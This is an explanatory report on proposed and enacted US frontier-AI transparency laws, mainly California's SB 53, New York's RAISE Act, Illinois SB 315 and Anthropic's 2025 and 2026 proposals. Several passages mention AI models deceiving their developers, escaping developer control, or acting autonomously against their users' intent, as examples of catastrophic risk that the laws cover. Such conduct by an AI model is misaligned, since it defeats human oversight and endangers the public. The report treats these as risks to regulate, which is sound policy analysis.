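# Industry-drafted proposals for a federal frontier AI transparency standard

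## What is a federal frontier AI transparency standard, and why do companies draft one?

A federal frontier AI transparency standard is a proposed United States law that would require developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models to publish how they manage severe risks and what their safety tests found. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. AI companies, investors, trade associations and think tanks wrote many of the existing drafts. California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own laws on the subject, so a federal draft has to specify both what developers must disclose and what happens to the state laws.

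In its basic form, a transparency law requires a developer to publish the tests and safeguards it has chosen for its models, and the developer can be taken to court if what it published was false. The law doesn't limit how dangerous a model can be or require government approval before release.

### The basic terms

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, supplies most of the vocabulary, and the New York and Illinois laws repeat its main definitions almost word for word. The statute, reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later training that modifies the model. Computing power is a practical proxy for capability because a developer can estimate it before training starts.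 Since the threshold will become outdated, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, beginning by 1 January 2027, whether to change it. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The same statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition would cover a model that guided someone through making a nerve agent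 that killed sixty people. It would not cover a chatbot that gave thousands of people bad financial advice, or a fall in a company's share price, which the statute explicitly excludes.

A safety framework is the document in which a developer explains how it looks for such risks and what it does when it finds them. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers cyber offence, the four classes of weapon above, sabotage by an AI system and loss of control. It sorts model capabilities into tiers and describes the safeguards, how the company responds to incidents, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone would need to run a copy of the model).

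A system card is narrower than a framework because it covers one model or release. Anthropic publishes one when it launches a new model, describing the model's capabilities, the safety evaluations the company ran and its assessment of the risks. The card reports the results of the tests that the developer committed to in its framework. SB 53 calls its version a transparency report and accepts a system card instead if it contains the required items.

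SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, whether or not the public sees the reports. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

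### From voluntary policy to legal duty

Safety frameworks began as company policy. Anthropic has had its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, and by July 2025 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar documents. California's legislature acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

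A company can drop a voluntary policy that it wrote. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) gives this as a reason for legislation, which would prevent developers from withdrawing disclosures that were "now voluntary" as models became more powerful. Anthropic later added competition to the pressures that might lead a developer to back out.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework on its website and comply with it, so breaking its own policy violates state law. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about the developer's compliance or about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

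That last duty still lets a developer loosen its framework, as long as it does so publicly and gives a reason. The statute lists ten subjects that a framework must address, from capability thresholds to internal governance, but for most of them it requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" the matter, so a cautious framework and a lax one could both comply.

### The state laws

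California acted first, after a stronger frontier-model bill failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as a much narrower, "very light-touch" attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. Besides the framework and the transparency report, SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger.

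New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was closer to California's law in its final version than in its original one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The framework duties are close to California's, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Assembly's version of the final text, on the New York State Senate website, also creates a supervisory office within the Department of Financial Services. Each large developer must file a statement of its ownership and contacts with the office and renew it every two years, and the developers jointly pay for the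 office.

The Illinois law goes furthest of the three. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the votes as 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house. Most of the law follows the other two, and it uses New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and penalties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says it adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, the first such requirement in the country. The auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit and framework requirements do not apply until 2028.

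Lawmakers cited by Dougherty (2026), a reporter for Capitol News Illinois, estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. Their estimate helps explain why supporters of SB 315 spoke of the states building a national standard without Congress.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. When a federal rule displaces a state rule, this is called preemption, and it takes different forms. Suppose a federal statute requires every new car to stop from 60 miles an hour within 150 feet, and one state requires it to stop within 130.

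If the federal statute expressly forbids states to set their own braking rules, the state rule is invalid. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Preemption* (2023), calls this express preemption. Without an express ban, a court may still find conflict preemption, either because nobody can obey both laws or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. A carmaker can obey both braking rules by fitting better brakes, so the dispute would be over whether Congress meant 150 feet as a minimum or as a settled balance between safety and cost. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so pervasive, as in nuclear safety, that it leaves no room for state rules.

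Ceiling and floor describe how much state law survives. Ceiling preemption displaces the 130-foot rule and any laxer one, while floor preemption displaces only state rules weaker than the federal one, so the 130-foot rule stands. Duke University (2022) describes a floor as an express preemption clause combined with a savings clause for stricter state requirements. A savings clause lists what the federal statute leaves alone, which can also include other things, such as an injured driver's right to sue.

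These clauses do not always settle which state laws a federal statute displaces. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a car-safety case, the Supreme Court held that federal rules displaced certain claims under state common law (law made by judges through their decisions) even though the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover them. The Congressional Research Service advises Congress that a court may find more preemption in a statute than its clause spells out. Courts have sometimes presumed instead that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers, but the Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently, and since 2016 lower courts have disagreed about whether it applies to express clauses at all. A few words in an AI bill could therefore determine which state laws survive. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill of July 2026, would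 have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" in several areas. In November, one of its sponsors announced a rewrite that would make it a floor, a minimum that states could exceed.

The arguments over federal preemption are much older than AI. Supporters of broad preemption want businesses that operate nationally to follow one set of rules, preferably written by expert federal agencies. Opponents want states to be able to experiment, think state governments answer more directly to their citizens, and note that injured people get compensation through state courts.

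The state laws also let developers follow federal rules in place of some state ones, even without preemption. California's emergency office may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's, and developers can then follow that rule instead. New York allows the same if it receives copies of the reports. Illinois extends the arrangement to risk mitigation and audits, so a federal law without an audit requirement could not replace all of SB 315 this way. Congress could in principle create considerable uniformity just by passing a law as demanding as those of the states.

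### The vote of July 2025

In the summer of 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state enforcement of most laws that restrict or regulate AI models and systems. This was much blunter than a federal ceiling, which replaces state rules with a federal one, because a moratorium can suspend state rules without replacing them. Its backers had attached the proposal to a budget bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a compromise had cut the period to five years before the provision failed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

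Anthropic published its transparency proposal on 7 July, six days after the vote. The company did not mention the vote in its announcement and offered the text for use at federal, state or international level, so the announcement does not show that the vote prompted the proposal. But the vote changed the context for every later draft. States remained free to legislate, and California did so within three months. Anyone who wanted a single national rule now had good reason to propose obligations that Congress could include in it.

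### Who drafts, and why

"Industry-drafted" is a loose label. It applies most clearly to texts that AI developers, such as Anthropic, publish under their own names. It also covers proposals from investors, whose returns depend on how the law treats the companies they own, and from trade associations, which speak for many member companies. For example, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents technology firms in Washington and also opposes individual state bills. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, arguing that the law risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. Think-tank drafts are borderline cases. The people who write them don't work for a developer, but the think tank's donors may include AI companies or their investors, so its funding, where known, is part of the draft's origin. A bill in Congress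 is its sponsors' work, even where it shares language with a company's proposal.

Anthropic says it wants a law that would bind it because the public deserves to see how developers handle these risks, because disclosure would give lawmakers evidence on whether stronger rules are needed, and because one federal framework would keep requirements consistent across the country. It argues that the law should leave out rigid technical standards set by government, which would do harm because testing methods go out of date within months.

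Companies also appear to have commercial reasons for drafting a standard, though these are inferred from their position and not stated by the companies themselves. A developer that already publishes a framework and system cards would find it fairly easy to comply with a law requiring them, while a rival that publishes little would have to catch up. The law would also remove any advantage a competitor might gain by withholding bad test results. A company that supplies the first workable text has some influence over whether Congress starts from disclosure or from something more demanding.

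Trade groups put more weight on the number of state laws. CCIA's chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, but those figures cover all AI legislation. Illinois became only the third state with a comprehensive law on frontier models in July 2026, and the three laws share their central definitions. On catastrophic risk, the patchwork that companies complain of has so far consisted of different deadlines, penalties and filings, plus an audit requirement in one state.

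## What did Anthropic propose in July 2025?

Anthropic published its proposal on 7 July 2025 as a blog post, which gives the main ideas and the reasons for them, and a two-page outline for legislators, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. Neither is a bill, so a legislature would still have had to set the penalties, decide which developers count as large and write most of the definitions.

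About a month before the proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a June essay for the *New York Times* that he wanted Congress and the White House to create a transparency standard. The essay opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which he called "far too blunt an instrument", as Quartz reported.

In the July post, Anthropic described the rules as an interim step, because companies, governments and academics might need months or years to agree on safety standards and testing methods. Anthropic offered the text for use at the "federal, state, or international level". The outline's wording reflects this, since it assigns enforcement to "the attorney general" without specifying a federal or a state one.

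### Which developers and which risks

Anthropic wanted the duties to fall only on the largest developers of the most capable models. A legislature would identify them by combining thresholds for computing power, computing cost, evaluation performance, annual revenue, and spending on research and development (R&D). Anthropic's examples of possible cutoffs, which it had discussed internally, were annual revenue of around $100 million, or R&D or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. It asked start-ups for their views on these numbers and left figures out of the outline.

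The spending figure matters for a company that has spent billions on training models but has little revenue. Anthropic did not make clear whether the rules would apply to such a company if its revenue stayed below $100 million. The Deep View's *Fight to make frontier AI less secretive*, a newsletter report from the same week, assumed that they would apply to any company that passed either cutoff. California later used only a revenue cutoff and set it five times higher. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that Anthropic had supported California's exemption for smaller companies and had proposed an early version of it.

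The outline defines catastrophic risks as threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and significant harm from models acting autonomously against the intent of their developers and users. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. It also leaves out cyberattacks that a person carries out with a model's help. If a criminal used a model to write software that shut down hospitals, the autonomy clause would not apply, because the model would be doing what its user intended. The clause could cover an AI agent that broke into a hospital's network on its own initiative.

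The omission of cyber risks is a little surprising, since Anthropic had already warned, according to The Deep View, that frontier models might pose real ones within two to three years. The company wrote in the post only that the risks "must include" weapons and misaligned autonomy, so a legislature could have added others. Anthropic listed offensive cyber operations among the priority risks in its June 2026 text.

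### What a developer would write and publish

The central duty is to "develop and follow" a Secure Development Framework (SDF), Anthropic's name for a safety framework, before deploying a model. The outline sets seven minimum standards. The SDF must:

- identify the models to which it applies;
- describe how the company plans to assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, including its standards, capability evaluations and mitigations;
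- address how the company can modify the SDF;
- name a corporate officer who is primarily responsible for carrying it out;
- describe how employees can raise concerns and what protects them from retaliation;
- require the company to confirm separately, before deployment, that it has implemented the SDF;
- provide for the company to keep copies of the SDF and its updates for at least five years.

Only the second item concerns the danger itself, and a developer can satisfy it with a description. The developer chooses the tests and decides which result, if any, would stop a release. The items on the officer and the copies would mostly help an investigator find the version in force when a particular model came out and know whom to question about it.

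The developer must post the SDF on a public website that it owns and maintains. When it deploys a new model, or adds a substantial new capability to an existing one, it must also publish a system card summarizing the tests, results and mitigations that the SDF required. Because the card is required only at deployment, a developer could use a powerful model internally for a year without publishing anything about that model's tests. SB 53 addresses internal use through the risk summaries that large developers send to the state.

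Besides the confirmation before deployment, the developer must certify on a public website that it complies with its SDF and describe the mitigations it has applied. Nobody outside the company has to check this self-certification. It is meant to create a public record so that the company can be held accountable if the certification is false.

### Where the post and the outline differ

The outline is stricter than the post in some respects and more lenient in others.

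| | Blog post | Outline |
|---|---|---|
| Following the SDF | The developer certifies that it complies | An express duty to follow it |
| Redactions | Sensitive information in the SDF; information affecting safety or security in the system card | Trade secrets and confidential business information as well, in both documents; the developer must identify and justify each omission |
| Banned statements | Lies about compliance | Intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance |
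| Penalties | None stated | Civil penalties for material violations, with no amounts |
| Time to cure a breach | None stated | 30 days |
| Preemption | No provision | No provision |

Anthropic's post makes lying about compliance an explicit violation and says this would focus enforcement on labs guilty of "purposeful misconduct". But the outline also requires a developer to follow its SDF, so a developer that departed from it would be in breach even if it admitted doing so. The attorney general could seek penalties for a material breach, but the outline does not define "material".

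Anthropic's outline also includes a right to cure, which gives a company time to correct a breach before it faces a penalty. The post does not mention it, and the outline says only "30-day right to cure", with no starting date and no exceptions. Last Week in AI Policy's *Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models* (2025) interprets it as covering any noncompliance. A company could cure a missing system card by publishing one, but it is much less clear what would cure a false claim to have tested a model that is already in public use. The company could correct the claim and run the test late, but people would have been using the untested model in the meantime.

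Neither text has a provision on preempting state AI laws. If Congress had enacted the outline as written, courts would have had to decide whether a stricter state rule conflicted with the federal one. On 23 July, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that the requirements would ideally come through a single national standard, though it still opposed barring states from acting if the federal government did not.

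### How a ban on lying is meant to protect employees

Anthropic listed the ban on false statements under whistleblower protection, although the ban itself gives employees no rights. Existing laws are supposed to provide the protection.

Many of those laws protect employees only when they report that their employer has broken the law. LawAI, a legal research institute, quotes an open letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected to this limit, because many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) similarly says that frontier AI employees can't disclose a violation if no law covers the conduct.

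Suppose a developer has promised in its SDF to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a dangerous pathogen. An engineer learns that managers skipped the test to meet a launch date. If no statute requires the test or makes the promise binding, the managers have probably done nothing illegal. If the engineer reports them to the attorney general's office and loses her job for it, a law protecting reports of illegal conduct might not cover her.

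Anthropic's rule would change her position in the following way:

1. The developer has to certify that it complied with its SDF.
2. Since it skipped the test, it cannot truthfully do so. If it certifies anyway, it breaks the law.
3. The engineer who reports the false certificate is now reporting a violation of law.
4. An existing whistleblower statute that protects such reports can therefore protect her from retaliation.
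5. The attorney general gets evidence from someone who knows what happened inside the company.

The last step matters because self-certification gives outsiders little information. AIWI argues that employees are much better placed than a regulator to detect risks in an industry that few outsiders understand. California's law works similarly. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that an employee who reports a company for breaching its SB 53 duties is reporting a violation of state law.

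The fourth step is a weak point because it needs an existing statute that covers the engineer. Federal protection varies by industry. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* cites separate statutes for railroad workers and food company employees, and notes that some statutes protect only reports made to the proper authorities. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create the first federal protections specifically for AI employees, but it was still a proposal when Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* discussed it in 2026. Even under a federal version of Anthropic's rule, the engineer might have had to rely on her state's law.

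She would also have nothing to report under the rule if the company had never promised the pathogen test. If the SDF doesn't mention a danger, the company may not have broken a promise or made a false certification. Grassley's bill would cover this case because it protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific" danger even if no one has broken a law. AIWI finds that only a few states have such a standard.

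In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic restated its proposal's tenets and added that the law should forbid developers to punish employees who raise concerns about violations. This would add the protection missing at the fourth step, though still only for concerns about violations.

### Three imaginary developers

Take three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, all large enough for the rules to apply.

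Alder has a weak framework, in which it promises to spend one afternoon asking each new model about nerve agents before the chief executive decides whether to release it. Alder complies with the outline because the framework covers all seven required items, and Alder does what it promised and reports the results in its system card. An attorney general might argue that the framework fails to "mitigate unreasonable Catastrophic Risks", as the outline requires, but the argument would be hard to win because the outline doesn't define "unreasonable" or set any standard of adequacy. Readers of the system card would at least learn how little testing Alder had done.

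Birch promises much more. It says outside biologists will test each model for six weeks, and that it won't release one that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. Then a competitor launches early, so Birch cancels the last four weeks of testing, releases its model and certifies that it followed its framework. Lying in the certificate violates the rule in both the post and the outline. Under the outline, failing to follow the framework is a second violation. Birch might escape a penalty by finishing the tests and correcting the certificate within 30 days, if the right to cure covers deliberate falsehoods.

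If Birch had openly announced that it was cutting the tests short, it would not have lied, but it would still have broken the outline's duty to follow the framework. Its position under the post alone is less certain. Anthropic wanted every published framework to come with a self-certification, which Birch could not truthfully give, but Anthropic attached no consequence to leaving it out.

Cedar publishes nothing. It has made no false statement, so the ban on lying does not apply, but it has broken the separate duties to publish a framework, a system card and a certificate. On the natural reading of the outline, the attorney general would notify Cedar, which would then have 30 days to post the documents on its website and could copy Alder's to do so.

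Birch therefore commits the worst breach, even though it tested its model for two weeks and Alder tested for an afternoon. Because the rule makes developers keep their promises, their lawyers could reasonably advise them to promise less.

### The first reactions

Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was pleased to see "a concrete plan coming from industry". He told The Deep View that many chief executives had said they wanted regulation but had then opposed every specific proposal. Axios called transparency a light-touch approach and related it to the Trump administration's lack of interest in strict rules.

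Critics had begun to object before the July text appeared, in response to Amodei's essay. The libertarian magazine Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* warned that the kind of regulation he wanted would keep new companies out and protect the profits of established ones. Anthropic responded in July by exempting smaller developers from its proposal. In October, Amodei added that Anthropic worked with tens of thousands of start-ups, that they were among its most important customers, and that harming them would make no business sense.

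That reply deals reasonably well with start-ups but not with large rivals that disclose less than Anthropic. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in the same week as the proposal, apparently without any safety information. If xAI met the size cutoffs, Anthropic's rule would have required it to publish a system card with test results that the public did not have.

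The Deep View observed that the proposal mostly formalized existing practice for firms that already published frameworks. Anthropic noted that companies could withdraw voluntary disclosures, and when it endorsed SB 53 later in 2025, it also argued that labs with more powerful models might have growing incentives to dial back their safety programmes. There was some evidence for this. According to The Deep View, OpenAI had recently said it would consider releasing models that it rated as high or even critical risk if competitors had already done so, and had stopped testing for manipulation and mass disinformation before release. But the July outline would not have prevented such changes, because it requires an SDF to cover the process for modifying it without limiting what the developer may modify.

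Others complained that the proposal set no safety standard. Last Week in AI Policy found it "very light on detail", but recognized that this was intentional. The Deep View compared self-certified frameworks to environmental reports written by oil companies. It preferred outside auditors, though it admitted that deciding who was qualified would be difficult. Anthropic argued that fixed standards soon go out of date, and wanted the requirements to start flexible and tighten as developers, governments and others agreed on good practice.

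This is a fair argument against writing a particular biology test into a statute, but a weaker one against auditors, because an auditor could check whether Birch had completed its six weeks of testing without any government standard for the tests. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose final draft came out that same week, shows that a flexible text can include more outside scrutiny. Transformer reported that companies signing the voluntary code would have to use external evaluators for a model that might be riskier than those already on the European market, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic's July text had neither requirement. The Future Society, a policy organization, criticized even the European code for leaving the most basic decisions about risk to the companies.

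Critics who said transparency rules would burden innovation were mainly objecting to state laws. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason that fifty state transparency laws would be burdensome and might make models harder to understand, but he thought national transparency regulation was "absolutely the way to go". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation of technology, objected that the leading state proposals went far beyond transparency, to audits and in some cases criminal penalties. Neither was really objecting to the kind of federal rule that Anthropic outlined a month later. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected to disclosure requirements themselves. When California's SB 53 became a transparency bill in the week of Anthropic's proposal, the group said that the bill's mandates carried "serious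 risks".

Anthropic answered in its comments of 23 July that the leading labs already had safety frameworks and were still innovating. It cited its own release of Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against misuse for weapons development. The example shows that a company can take precautions and still release a competitive model. It is weaker evidence of how burdensome a legal duty would be, since a mistake in a published document could then lead to a dispute with an attorney general. In October, Amodei responded to the related argument that state regulation would give China the lead in AI. He said that selling advanced American chips to China was a far greater danger than one state law covering only the largest companies.

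On the day of the announcement, Axios wondered how many of the industry's ideas the Trump administration would include in its AI Action Plan. The plan came out on 23 July. Anthropic welcomed much of it but wrote that it would have liked more on transparency.

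## What does Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 add?

The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published on 10 June, keeps most of the disclosure duties in the July 2025 outline. It adds outside evaluators, security requirements and a government agency that might be able to stop a release. The framework is much longer than the outline, at about twenty pages, but it is still a policy paper that legislators would have to turn into a bill. Anthropic lists options for how a government should block a dangerous model, the hardest matter, but doesn't choose between them. The second half of the paper recommends public investment in defences against biological and cyber attacks.

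| | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The largest; example cutoffs of about $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in R&D or capital spending | Over 10^25 training operations, plus over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI R&D |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; misaligned autonomy | Biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, automated R&D |
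| Safety framework | Publish and follow; seven required items | Publish and follow; four required items |
| Certification | On a public website, plus a confirmation before deployment | Yearly, to a government agency |
| Risk report | None | Every six months |
| System card | For a new model or a substantial new capability | For a general release that is materially more capable, or less protected, than earlier ones |
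| Incident report | None | Within 15 days |
| Outside evaluation | None | At least one independent evaluator, within six months of enactment |
| Security | No separate duty | A programme for the whole development environment, with regular penetration tests |
| Employees | Framework describes how to raise concerns; ban on lying brings in existing whistleblower laws | Ban on lying, anonymous internal channels, ban on retaliation |
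| Penalties | Civil, no amounts; 30 days to cure | Civil, rising with repeated violations and global revenue; no cure period |
| Stopping a model | No power | Several options |

### Why Anthropic went further

In December 2025, Anthropic was still asking Congress for the transparency rules it had proposed in July. In June 2026, it conceded that "transparency alone is not sufficient for advanced AI".

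Amodei explained the change in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with the framework. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but did not know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy, where a fixed list of requirements could direct 95% of the compliance effort to things that mattered little while omitting some of the biggest risks. Disclosure seemed to him the right rule for that period because it would produce evidence for a better-targeted law later.

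Amodei thinks this evidence now exists, chiefly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. According to Anthropic's launch page, which has the same title as the essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the model discovered thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposed regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. He added that models might soon be more like nuclear material and need even stricter rules, but he did not want to legislate for that yet.

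This argument is good for cyber risk but weaker for the other three risks. Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks might not be far behind, yet the framework imposes the same duties for all four. His earlier concern about fixed lists also remains, which may be why Anthropic still does not require any particular test.

### Which developers and which risks

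The computing threshold, 10^25 operations, is a tenth of California's. Under the spending test, a company that spends heavily but has little revenue would clearly have to comply, a point the July text left open. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects that training a dangerous model will take less computing power over time, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

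The list of risks now includes automated research and development as well as offensive cyber operations. In automated research and development, AI systems build better AI, which could speed up the other risks.

The list of risks no longer includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. They appear only in the general definition of catastrophic risk, which Anthropic would take from California's SB 53. A developer would therefore have to report a mass poisoning that its model had helped to cause, but the framework would not require it to test beforehand whether the model could help with one. Anthropic explains the list in general terms, saying it chose risks that are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term.

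### What developers would publish and report

The safety framework has changed least. Anthropic kept the July items on the models covered, risk assessment, the officer in charge and the process for changes, but dropped the duty to keep old versions for five years.

Certification is weaker in one respect, because Anthropic no longer asks for it to be public, as it did in July 2025. Under the June 2026 proposal, the certification would only go to the agency, once a year, but the agency could seek a penalty for a material misrepresentation.

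The most important new document is the risk report. Every six months, it summarizes what a developer's models can do in each risk category, which threats the developer is tracking, what protections it has applied and how much risk remains. Anthropic adds a demanding test, which is that someone who reads only the public version should be able to reach "a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone who has seen everything. Companies could still redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but a redaction that hid the main reason for concern would fail this test.

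The report must also cover models that the developer uses only internally, if they are substantially riskier than the ones it sells. This narrows the July outline's gap on internal use, though the developer decides what counts as "substantially riskier".

The paper is inconsistent about when developers should publish system cards. Its summary calls for a card whenever a developer releases a covered model or adds a major capability. The recommended provision requires one only for the general release of a model that is materially more capable than the developer's earlier models or has materially weaker safeguards. If legislators copied the provision, a developer could offer a model to selected customers without publishing a card, and the public might have to wait for the next risk report to read about it.

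Anthropic's proposal would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they discover it or learn facts that would make a reasonable person believe it had happened. Unlike in California, the theft of model weights would count as an incident even if nobody is hurt. The 15-day deadline is much longer than the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois, and the proposal leaves out California's 24-hour rule for emergencies. The reports would be exempt from public records laws.

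Developers would also have to protect model weights, training systems and internal processes against outsiders and their own staff, and hire or assign people to test those defences by attacking them. They would publish a general description of their security programme, and the agency could ask for the details. Anthropic also wants channels for reporting distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

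### How the independent evaluator would work

Anthropic writes that "self-assessment is not enough" but admits that a mature field of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. Under its proposal, developers would have six months after enactment to engage an independent evaluator.

The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review of the latest risk report, covering whether the information was adequate, the analysis rigorous, and the redactions justified, and whether the evaluator disagreed with any key claim. It would have to give its own view of the level of risk, not just check that the company kept its promises. It could not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture or cost, but it could generally publish anything else, including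 complaints about how the developer behaved during the review.

Under the proposal, an evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer, and the people doing the review could not have major conflicts of interest. Anthropic suggests that evaluators certify their independence by disclosing their funding, shareholdings, board seats and past employment. Legislators could also require a waiting period before evaluators' staff take jobs with developers, or set up a common industry fund so that no evaluator depends on one company's fees.

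These rules still let the developer choose its own evaluator, a danger Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". It proposes that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria fixed in advance, such as the rigour of their published reasoning. Agencies could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Random assignment would address the problem best, but Anthropic says only that agencies "could" do it. In the first years there might also be very few qualified evaluators, and perhaps only a handful of companies to pay them. An evaluator with so few possible clients would have a reason to stay on good terms with all of them, even if it owned no shares in any.

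Anthropic would ideally like a government agency to be able to do all the work of private evaluators itself, at first alongside them and perhaps eventually in their place.

### How the government might stop a model

Anthropic puts the ban on false statements, the civil penalties and the protection of employees among its firm recommendations. The power to stop a model comes under "possible approaches". In the main one, an agency reads the system cards, risk reports and evaluators' reviews and looks for one of four violations:

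1. The developer has not completed and published the required documents or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment, the independent evaluation or both found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

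If the agency finds a violation, it could seek a fine for deploying a model with inadequate protections, or bar the developer from deploying further covered models until the developer has corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could require the developer to restrict access to a model already in use.

Anthropic also suggests ways to limit the agency's power. The agency might have to sue for these remedies, with a fast track or temporary orders where catastrophe is imminent. It could act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, whoever made them, and developers could challenge its decisions in an expedited court review. Legislators could choose which of these limits and remedies to combine.

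The ban on acting on its own assessment would be a major constraint on the agency. Suppose government scientists test a model and conclude that it could help a novice make a pathogen, but both the developer and its evaluator have rated the risk as low. The agency could not act on its scientists' finding and could only argue that the evaluator was unqualified or had been given too little time. If the government had taken over the evaluator's job, as Anthropic hopes it eventually might, the scientists' finding would be the independent evaluation, and the ban would restrain the agency very little. Anthropic doesn't discuss how the ban would fit with government evaluation.

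The proposal also gives developers a reason to understate risk. If a developer candidly reports a significant remaining risk, the agency has grounds to act against the developer, whose lawyers will therefore prefer a milder report. The main check on this is an evaluator willing to disagree in public.

The framework is also weaker than the FAA comparison suggests. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, but Anthropic's text doesn't require a developer to get approval from the evaluator or the agency before releasing a model. The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which may be months old, and the violation concerning catastrophic risk refers to models "as deployed". An agency could stop a developer's next model based on what it learned about the last one, but it would probably not learn about the first dangerous model until people had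 started using it. If the developer had published the weights, an order to restrict access would not affect copies that others had downloaded.

The three imaginary developers from the July proposal would fare differently under Anthropic's. Alder, which tests each model for an afternoon, could still write a weak framework because Anthropic's proposal sets no minimum amount of testing. Alder's evaluator would publicly describe the tests as thin, but thin testing is not itself a listed violation. The agency could act if the evaluator also found a significant risk, or if the agency could show that Alder's report did not contain everything the law required.

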